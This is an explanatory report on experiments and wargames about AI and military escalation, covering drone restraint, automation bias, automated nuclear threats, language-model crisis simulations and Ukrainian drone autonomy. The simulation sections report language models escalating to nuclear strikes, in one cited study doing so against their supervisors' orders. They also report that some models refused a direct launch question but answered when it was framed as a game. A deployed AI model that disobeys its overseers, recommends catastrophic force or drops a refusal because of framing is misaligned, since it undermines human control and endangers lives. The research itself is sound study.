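In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) uses these incidents to introduce what he calls remote-controlled restraint. He argues that a state has less reason to retaliate for losing a drone than for losing a crewed aircraft. Its leaders are less angry and feel less need to weaken the enemy's forces or protect the state's reputation for toughness.

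Because real incidents can differ in many ways, he tested the idea with what he calls comparative wargames. He gave teams of national security professionals a crisis in which a rival shoots down an American military aircraft, and each team wrote a plan for responding. He randomly assigned whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, and kept everything else the same. He had already described the games in *Game of Drones* (2019), and a later survey experiment he ran on military officers supported the findings.

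According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk there, every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, and no team that lost a drone did. A split this complete can be convincing even with few teams. If there were, say, four teams of each kind and four proposals to strike in all, it would happen by chance only once in 70 if the type of aircraft made no difference.

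This is evidence against the worry about flash war. In the worked example of a cascade, the outcome depended on k, the size of each reply relative to the last. People who let the loss of a drone pass are choosing a k well below 1. President Trump gave a similar reason for restraint after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, noting that nobody had been in it.

Because drones put no crew at risk, leaders may send them into more dangerous places, and Lin-Greenberg expects confrontations to become more frequent but generally less intense. The net effect depends on how much more often drones are shot down and how much less often a shootdown leads to retaliation. For example, if eight in ten shootdowns of crewed aircraft led to retaliatory strikes but only one in ten drone shootdowns did, there would have to be eight times as many drone shootdowns to cause the same number of strikes.

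This result doesn't apply directly to autonomous weapons. Lin-Greenberg studied remotely piloted aircraft, and the restraint came from people who had time to think about what they had lost. Software doesn't get angry, which might help, but it also won't treat a drone as less important than a pilot unless programmed to. In Altmann and Sauer's drone swarm scenario, no crew would die in the first exchange, but each swarm would still have to fire immediately to survive. The experiment therefore shows people restraining escalation, while claim A concerns situations in which people are too slow to do so.

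The RAND game suggests another limit to Lin-Greenberg's result. Its players tolerated losing an uncrewed ship, but after they also lost uncrewed aircraft, they ran out of patience and sank a submarine. Lin-Greenberg's teams had to respond to the loss of only one aircraft, so his result shows little about how people respond to repeated losses.

### Trusting the machine's advice

Claim B, that people still decide but have too little time, depends partly on what they do with a machine's advice. In studies of automation bias, people often trust machines too much, while in studies of algorithm aversion, they grow more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that a person's knowledge of AI helps determine which tendency is stronger.

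In a preregistered experiment, a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries carried out an identification task in a national-security setting, with help from a decision aid. The countries' AI industries differ in size. The experimenters, who had recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance, described the aid as either a human or an AI, and as either highly competent or less so.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge tended to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be also made a difference.

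A simple invented example shows why both errors matter. Suppose a system judges 100 radar contacts and gets 95 right.

| Reviewer | Mistakes corrected | Correct judgments overruled | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 95 |
| Knows the system's weaknesses | 3 of 5 | 1 of 95 | 97 |
| Distrusts the system | 3 of 5 | 10 of 95 | 88 |

The distrustful reviewer is the least accurate of the three. But if the system is recommending retaliation for an attack that may not have happened, wrongly accepting its advice could do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it. A reviewer who accepts everything would then be the most dangerous, because they would provide no check on the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may follow a system even when they have information that contradicts it, which weakens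 their control over it.

The result may be a problem for armed forces that plan to rely on training. A short course on AI might move an officer from mild distrust to overconfidence, and only much more experience would bring better judgment. It's not certain that training has this effect, because Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the aid each person received but not how much the person already knew. People who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in education, work and age, and some of those differences could explain the curve.

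Most of the 9,000 participants had presumably never identified targets professionally, and nobody's life depended on their answers. A trained radar operator could be more careful, or could have become used to agreeing with a system that is nearly always right. The main findings also concern knowledge and trust, not how long people had to answer. So the study makes it more plausible that people defer to machines, which is one link in claim B, but it doesn't show that they defer more when they are rushed.

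### Automated nuclear threats

Claim C usually rests on the assumption that states delegate to machines to act faster. Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz examined a different motive in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). They asked whether a nuclear threat works better when a machine will carry it out. They published the final version as *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

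They start from the problem that a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be close to suicide. In War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, they add that the stigma against using nuclear weapons makes such threats even less believable. Strategists often compare such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has an advantage. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the irrationality of launching won't stop the computer unless someone has programmed it to take that into account.

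The experiment's scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. One group of participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Another read that an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack. A third group read a vaguer threat, which was less effective than either of the others.

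Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on three British samples. For the second, they removed the sentences that stated whether Putin or a computer had the final say, because this wording might have exaggerated the contrast. The Members of Parliament (MPs) in the third sample read both explicit versions of the threat, in random order, because they were too few to divide into groups.

| Sample | Did automation make a Russian launch seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for NATO strikes? | Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? |
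|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Yes | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No, about 39 percent for both threats | Yes, by about 9 points | No |

Oddly, the MPs were more willing to back down although they didn't think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and that people facing a possible nuclear war may act on the worst case. They also suggest MPs might find it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

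Both explanations are plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance. Nine percentage points of 117 is about ten people. According to the paper, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, but the MPs were tested on three outcomes. A strict correction for three tests would lower the significance threshold to about 1.7 percent, which the finding would narrowly miss.

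Among the first group of citizens, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 percent when it was not. But between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, so automation strengthened the threat without making it decisive. The paper had also predicted that an automated threat would make Russia look more menacing and increase support for military spending. It found no significant effect on either, perhaps because any nuclear threat already alarmed people greatly.

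In the delegation game of the previous section, such leverage would increase a, the gain from being the only side to delegate, and could tempt a state to delegate even if its forces were already fast enough. But participants were told as fact that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automatic system was on. In a real crisis, a government would have to guess. The paper acknowledges that this uncertainty could weaken the effect and leaves the question for later research.

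Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford University, has seen players choose automation for another reason. In her nuclear crisis games, players who feared a total breakdown of their command system surprisingly often wanted to let algorithms decide on a counterstrike, according to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article republished by Reader Supported News. Others gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. Perimeter follows the same logic, which also fits Horowitz's argument that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they doubt their ability to retaliate. But Schneider's game is short and stressful by design, and players rarely had to say how the automation would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended, so it was easier to choose automation in the game than it would be with a real arsenal.

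### Players and commanders

All of these studies use substitutes for the people whose decisions would matter. Experiments often use students, who are easy to recruit but have no experience of command and no career at stake. Members of the public in online surveys have the same disadvantages and spend only a few minutes on the problem. Real leaders would also have advisers, allies, and institutions that slow them down or push them on.

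The psychological gap between elites and the public may be smaller than it looks. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 pairs of experiments, in which the two groups generally responded to changes in a scenario in the same ways. But other researchers have found large gaps in how willing the two groups are to use nuclear weapons at all, and in the Estonia study the MPs differed from the public on two of the three outcomes. The average MP isn't a nuclear expert either, and no one has run these experiments on a sample of presidents.

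Wargames with professional players also have limits. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that wargames are more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences and are shaped by their training and habits. But players bring the habits of their own country. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a Taiwan crisis game run at George Mason University, Americans played the Chinese side, and the organisers warned that the players might have assumed Chinese leaders would think as they did. This is a serious problem for research on escalation, which depends on each side misreading the other. When players on both sides come from the same culture, a game may produce fewer misunderstandings than a real crisis would, or different ones.

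Scripts remove a different kind of doubt, about what is actually happening. Lin-Greenberg's teams knew that a rival had shot down their aircraft, and the participants in the Estonia study knew that the launch system was on. In 1983, by contrast, Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether the missiles reported by his warning system existed. Stating the facts clearly helps an experimenter get clean results, but it removes the ambiguity that would make a real flash war so dangerous.

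### Few experiments vary speed

The studies agree most clearly that human deaths change a crisis. Wong's players reacted sharply to the first deaths, and Lin-Greenberg's teams retaliated only when an aircraft had a crew. The studies also show that people use automation to send signals, for example by changing a ship's autonomous setting, and respond to it as a signal when a computer controls a threat.

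Horowitz and Kahn found overconfidence among people with a little knowledge of AI, while the British public thought an automated Russian launch system was more likely to cause an accident. These results seem to conflict, but both can be right, since people may trust a machine that advises them and fear one that an enemy has pointed at them. That would be a bad combination in a crisis, because each side would underrate the danger of its own system and overrate the danger of the other's.

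None of these studies isolates the effect of speed. Lin-Greenberg varied the presence of a crew, Horowitz and Kahn varied the adviser, and Schwartz and Horowitz varied who or what would launch. RAND's game included speed as part of the setting but had no slower version for comparison. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) did compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones, but in battles between companies of soldiers, to see how well the vehicles fought.

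More recent work with officials has not necessarily come closer to testing the effect of shorter decision time. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a game for defence attachés about a conflict between NATO and Russia in the Arctic, was designed to find out whether an AI could play a realistic opponent. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, is a closer model. In early 2023, CSIS ran randomised crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, and varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. The same design could vary how long players have to decide.

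Such a test might give some teams five minutes for each decision and others an hour, and count how many escalate by responding with more force than they received. If 20 percent of the slow teams and 40 percent of the hurried teams would escalate, researchers would need about 80 teams of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With five players per team, that is 800 people. Schwartz and Horowitz could recruit that many members of the public through a survey company, but assembling 800 experienced officers for an afternoon would be much harder.

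## Simulated crises played by language models

Experienced players are scarce, but researchers can run hundreds of crisis games with a language model, the kind of text-generating software behind ChatGPT. Several teams have done this since 2024. The model plays a state's leader. It receives a description of its country, its rivals and the crisis, then picks from a fixed list of actions that may range from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear attack. Software works out the consequences and adds them to the text for the next turn. The researchers score each action for severity, usually without showing the model the scores, to track whether the crisis is getting worse. They often also have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses, though this text may not show what produced the choice.

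### Eight invented countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days in a world of eight countries. The countries are named after colours, but their situations resemble real ones. For example, Red doesn't accept Pink's independence, and Orange wants its historic borders back, by war if necessary. In each run, one language model played all eight countries. Every day, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27.

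All five models are now old. Four had been trained using people's ratings of model answers, partly to make them less harmful. GPT-4-Base, a raw version of GPT-4, had not. Each model played ten runs from each of three starting points: no crisis, an invasion and a cyberattack. These are the results for the runs that started with no crisis. A higher score means more escalation.

| Model | Score, day 1 | Score, day 8 | Score, day 14 | Average score | Nuclear strikes as share of actions |
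|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.85 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 9.78 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.15 | 22.18 | 26.02 | 20.87 | 0.21% |
| Claude 2 | 2.17 | 5.10 | 4.28 | 4.79 | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.23 | 4.65 | 4.22 | 4.44 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.80 | 26.52 | 26.50 | 19.10 | 7.08% |

Every model escalated in the first week, even when there was nothing to react to. In some runs escalation jumped by more than 50 percent in a day, and the researchers found no pattern in these jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons from any starting point. GPT-4-Base used them often, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera's team suspects that the models learned to escalate from writing on international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down, but the team has not tested this.

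Unlike the shots in the worked example of a cascade, the scores don't keep multiplying. GPT-3.5's score rose by about 12 percent a day in the first week and by less than 3 percent a day in the second. The rules may explain part of this, since they limited how much a country could do in a day.

### How the score works

Rivera's team sorted the 27 actions into six levels. Level x scores 2 to the power of x, minus 4.

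| Level | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Start peace negotiations | −2 |
| Status quo | Wait, or send a message | 0 |
| Posturing | Build up the army, form an alliance | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Criticise a country publicly, acquire nuclear weapons | 12 |
| Violent escalation | Targeted attack, full invasion | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | Tactical strike, full nuclear attack | 60 |

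Suppose that in one day Blue signs a trade agreement (−2), builds up its army (4) and publicly criticises Red (12), for a total score of 14. If the list had no option for public criticism, Blue might send Red an angry message instead, which scores 0, and its total would be 2, although its attitude to Red would be the same. If Blue publicly criticised three countries in one day, it would score 36, more than the 28 it would get if its only action were one attack.

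Each day's score is the average across all eight countries, which can hide a catastrophe. If one country launches a full nuclear attack while the other seven each take two peaceful steps, the average is (60 − 28) / 8 = 4. The average is also 4 if every country builds up its army once and no one fights.

GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons more than 30 times as often as GPT-3.5, as a share of its actions, yet it had a lower average escalation score because GPT-3.5 took about 580 actions per run against about 290. Calculated from the published counts, about half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are therefore a better guide to danger than the overall score. Rivera's team also calculated the scores on two other scales, because researchers disagree about how to measure escalation.

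### Models and experts in the same game

Rivera's team had no human players to compare the models with. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, through a simulated crisis in which Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first advised the president on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned what to do after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Separately, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

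GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The results on aggression were mixed, though later writers sometimes cite this study as showing that models are much more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the new weapon handle the targeting, and after the misfire all three more often called for a surge in arms production.

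Other findings are more worrying for anyone who wants advice from such a model. The president's orders included avoiding escalation with China, yet GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included those orders, perhaps because protecting American lives came first on the list. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models chose, which suggests they would be little help in predicting how a particular opponent will react.

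### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In 21 games totalling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move and announced an intention. They then secretly and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from what they had announced. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

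In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic strikes, meaning attacks on cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time when an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure also covers nuclear threats and signals. At the level of tactical use or above, the rate was 18 percent.

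The 95 percent figure may slightly overstate the share of games with nuclear use. Payne counts every choice of 450 or more as tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats, and he mentions three cases of a state threatening strategic strikes before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Deadlines made the biggest difference. Nine games were open-ended, with only a distant 40-turn maximum, and in the other twelve the side with more territory at a fixed turn would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It reached the tactical-use level in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. In one deadline game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic strikes and won.

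All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that Payne added to imitate accidents. The rule gives any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and it turned GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725 into 1,000. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. The rule can only make an action more severe, and the rival never learns that the move was an accident.

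Payne's territorial rule matters more. Each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores, and a large enough territorial lead wins the game. Suppose a rival launches an all-out conventional war, which scores 100. Withdrawing to the starting line (0) puts a state 100 points behind, a symbolic concession (−5) puts it 105 behind, and a limited nuclear strike (450) puts it 350 ahead. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a state that chooses it alone can win. Under these rules, models that never made concessions were playing sensibly.

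### Goals, wording and newer models

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, complained of alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. Other writers in War on the Rocks ran their own simulation, expecting the models to escalate, but the models found peaceful ways out, even after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the writers gave Red the explicit goal of resolving a long-standing dispute on its own terms.

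Some of Payne's scenarios encourage escalation much more strongly than that. In one, the model is told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success requires decisive nuclear action. This was the scenario in which Gemini chose all-out nuclear war.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, measured how much simple changes could reduce escalation. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment, starting without a crisis, using a small model, Mistral-7B. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

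| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last change also eliminated nuclear strikes and slowed the rise in scores over the 14 days, but did not stop it. The results come from one model, and it is not very surprising that a model de-escalates when asked to. Rivera's team had also varied its prompts, for instance by telling the models that nobody would really be hurt, and found no significant change in average scores. Background details seem to matter less than what the prompt asks the model to do.

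Models have changed since 2024, but they still escalate in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including GPT-4o and o1, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion. However, the paper counts economic pressure, harsh rhetoric, military posturing and leaving an alliance as escalation, so its rates are not directly comparable with Payne's.

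The language of the prompt can affect a model's choices in a simulated crisis. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models read the same story in different languages and chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch against an enemy who cannot retaliate. The paper's full title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to launch. Several of the models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests for such effects by adding sentences about threats to a state's survival or the size of a weapon to otherwise identical scenarios.

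### What the researchers say about artificial games

Payne agrees that his games are artificial and says this was deliberate. Critics might say that the Cold War setting steered the models towards Cold War behaviour. He replies that each model behaved much the same whichever country it played, and that the three models behaved very differently after reading the same text. This is a good answer on whether the models differ, but a weaker one on how much they escalated overall, because the rules and wording could have pushed all three in the same direction. Payne also says that such games become useful once researchers have calibrated them against human reasoning, but no people played his games.

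Rivera's team calls its study a proof of concept and warns against using it to predict real events. But they argue that prompts with conflict built in are not unrealistic, because a military would also give its model goals and a history of its rivals. This seems right, and it means that much of the danger would come from what officers wrote in the prompt.

### Speed, and advice to hurried staff

The games measure time in turns rather than minutes. In Rivera's simulation, a turn is a day and every action takes effect at once. Payne's deadlines don't give the models less time to think either, since a model goes through the same steps on every turn, however many remain. A deadline makes defeat certain unless something changes. GPT-5.2's behaviour therefore fits the argument that leaders who fear imminent defeat will escalate, but it is not evidence about the effects of shorter thinking time.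 Even the link to fear of defeat is uncertain, because the scenarios with deadlines also described more serious threats.

The games come closer to claim A because two programs respond to each other with no person in between, but they did not always produce a cascade. In one of Payne's scenarios, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic strikes within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. No language model is known to have launch authority, and several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep the decision to launch with people.

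Armed forces use language models for advice. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five of them on military planning in a simulated conflict. An Air Force colonel on the team said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term". By July 2025, according to Elbaum and Panter, American national-security staff were using commercial models for scenario planning and suggesting courses of action. American forces reportedly also used language models in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

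This makes the simulations relevant to claim B. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. With an hour, the officer could ask the question in several ways, see how much the answers differ and discuss them with colleagues. With five minutes, the officer would probably ask once and pass on an answer that depended heavily on a few hastily chosen words. Automation bias would make that answer harder to question.

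Elbaum and Panter propose teaching staff to write better prompts, and think calls to restrict the models are therefore premature. Standard prompts written in peacetime would help a hurried officer more than training alone. But Elbaum and Panter measured only how far the countries escalated, not whether those countries achieved their goals. A prompt that tells the model to look for de-escalation could produce bad advice if the attack were real.

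## Drones and autonomy in Ukraine

Ukrainian and Russian officers have worked with partly automated weapons under fire for more than four years. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). A person steers most of these drones by remote control, so the figure does not measure autonomy.

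CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found no truly autonomous systems on the battlefield. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have instead automated individual tasks, which a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

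### Finding targets on video

Ukraine's main battlefield-management software is Delta, a shared digital map that soldiers open in a web browser. It combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio messages and reports from units. One part, Vezha, shows live drone video, which an AI program called Avengers scans for vehicles and equipment.

In the process James Andreasen describes in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, software proposes targets and people select them. Andreasen is an American Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the US mission that supports Ukraine. When the Avengers software detects a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the video feed. A person looks at it, classifies it only as far as the evidence allows, and puts it on a map with its position and the time, where every authorised user can see it. The commander responsible for that area,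 who already has the authority to attack, can then order a strike with whatever weapon is available.

Avengers is a targeting-support system, and nearly all the figures about its performance come from the Ukrainian government. The Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* credits it with identifying 70 percent of enemy equipment across more than 100,000 video streams a month, and states that a human always makes the final decision to attack. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025), Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, gave an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. The ministry's explanation gives no false-alarm rate, which would show how often humans have to reject the system's detections.

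Other software handles the next step, matching targets to weapons. Once a person has chosen a target, GIS Arta, which Ukrainian programmers developed for the artillery after 2014, uses the target's position to work out which nearby guns should fire at it.

Ukraine authorizes local commanders in advance to fire, which is a form of pre-delegation, though to people and not machines. Andreasen thinks this matters as much as the technology. American units also have capable software, but a target may pass through several systems and headquarters before anyone is allowed to fire at it.

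### The last 500 metres

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. With the Ukrainian VGI-9 module, one of the most widely used, the pilot flies the drone to the target area, finds and confirms a target on the video, then locks onto it. From then on an onboard computer steers the drone into the target, even if the radio link fails. This is called terminal guidance. In a similar drone by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the computer takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

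A person selects the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon as the term is usually defined. A VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections while the link holds, but once jamming cuts it, nobody can call off the attack if the target turns out to be an ambulance.

Some products give the machine a larger role in selecting targets. A module from the Ukrainian company ZIR System, about the size of a bar of soap, automatically detects vehicles and people and locks on from a kilometre away. The company is working towards a drone that flies to a zone, finds a target and attacks it without any contact with an operator. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a specialist describes an intermediate system: the operator guides the drone to the right area and, if the link fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it. This is an autonomous weapon, because the operator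 selects the area and perhaps the type of target, but the machine selects the specific object to attack. The specialist did not want to use this approach for a 200-kilometre flight, because an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Russia has also automated some drone functions. The Lancet, a drone that can circle while its crew looks for a target, gained automated terminal guidance around the end of 2023, according to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026). The Strategist, an Australian defence website, cites the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that newer Russian models, the Geran Seeker and the Molniya, carry onboard target recognition and are already in extensive use. Onboard recognition makes it possible for a drone to choose its own target, but its presence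 doesn't prove that Russian crews allow this.

Longer-range drones are not always more autonomous in their final approach. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which has flown more than 1,250 kilometres to hit Russian oil refineries, follows parts of its route automatically, but CSIS found that people mostly controlled the final approach. Analysts prepare a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission.

### Interceptors and swarms

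In August 2025 Ukraine began deploying human-piloted interceptor drones against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Varenikova's *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (2026) reports that AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones by June 2026. Pilots remain important in drone interception as well. Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Fedorov announced confirmed kills by interceptors whose operators were hundreds to thousands of kilometres away.

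People normally send an interceptor after a particular incoming drone, and software may then help to finish the chase. Delegating more of this to software is relatively easy to justify, since the target is an attacking weapon with nobody aboard. The Fourth Law told CSIS of a plan to place sentry drones in front of a trench, where they would launch themselves on detecting an enemy FPV drone, without anyone approving each interception. This would closely resemble the automatic guns that navies have used for decades to protect ships.

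Swarms are at an earlier stage. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled every machine remotely. CSIS described true swarming, in which drones communicate and adapt together, as limited to small experiments. By September 2025 one Ukrainian unit had reportedly used coordinating software from the company Swarmer on more than 100 missions, usually with about three drones. People set the target area and decided whether to attack, while the software decided when each drone would strike. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, also sends many drones at once to overwhelm defences, but those drones do not necessarily coordinate themselves.

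### How many, and how often they hit

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of that year's nearly 2 million drones. For 2025, *Drone Wars*, from the British politician Tom Tugendhat's newsletter The Reset, puts the share at half. That was the share Ukraine intended to buy, and it may be far from what reached the front. One large maker, NORDA Dynamics, had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by early 2026, enough to equip roughly 1 percent of the approximately 4.5 million drones Ukraine made in 2025. Other companies also make modules, but reaching half would take many companies of that size.

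CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A crew would then need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The study's interviews included companies that sell these systems, so the higher figure is probably best treated as an informed estimate by people with an interest in it.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans give a reason for caution. They cite a count by a man who fought on the Ukrainian side, in which 43 percent of FPV missions hit, 31 percent failed because of jamming and another 10 percent failed to detonate. If terminal guidance had prevented every jamming failure, and those missions had then hit as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been 43 out of 69, or about 62 percent. To reach 70 or 80 percent, the guidance would also have to correct pilots' mistakes or other faults.

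Andreasen writes that many experienced Ukrainian pilots prefer to fly the final attack by hand because they destroy more targets that way. A good pilot can pick the exact point to hit and notice when the system has locked onto the wrong thing. CSIS put the success rate of ordinary FPV missions at 10 to 15 percent and that of very skilled operators at 30 to 50 percent. The automated systems aim only for a "reasonable radius" around the target, so they may make a novice fairly accurate without matching an expert's ability to hit the weak part of a tank. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot accounts for up to 80 percent of a mission's success.

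### Minutes from detection to fire

Ukrainian officials often advertise their sensor-to-shooter times, but they measure them between different start and end points. Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* summarises an interview in which Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, gave the longest initial time. The best-known recent figure comes from the August 2026 New York Times article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*.

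| Army and period | Time | Interval | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Donbas, 2014–15 | Minutes | Detection to strike | Military analysts, cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans |
| Russia, 2022 | Sometimes close to 3 hours | Detection to fire | Ukrainian soldiers' recollections, same study |
| Ukraine, before Delta | Up to 72 hours | Detection to passing on strike data | Deputy defence minister |
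| Ukraine, manual method | 15–20 minutes or more | Observer's detection to opening fire | Defence ministry |
| Ukraine, before the change | At least 20 minutes | Report of a position to first artillery rounds | One battalion's chief of staff |
| Ukraine, 2026 | 3–5 minutes | Report of a position to first artillery rounds | The same officer |

None of these figures comes from a published trial with stated methods. The drop to between three and five minutes is one officer's account of artillery, though The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* repeated it as a general result for drone strikes. Depending on the starting point, Ukraine has become four to seven times or several hundred times faster. The smaller improvement is more believable for front-line artillery. The 72-hour figure may describe the slowest cases, where information had to pass through several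 headquarters.

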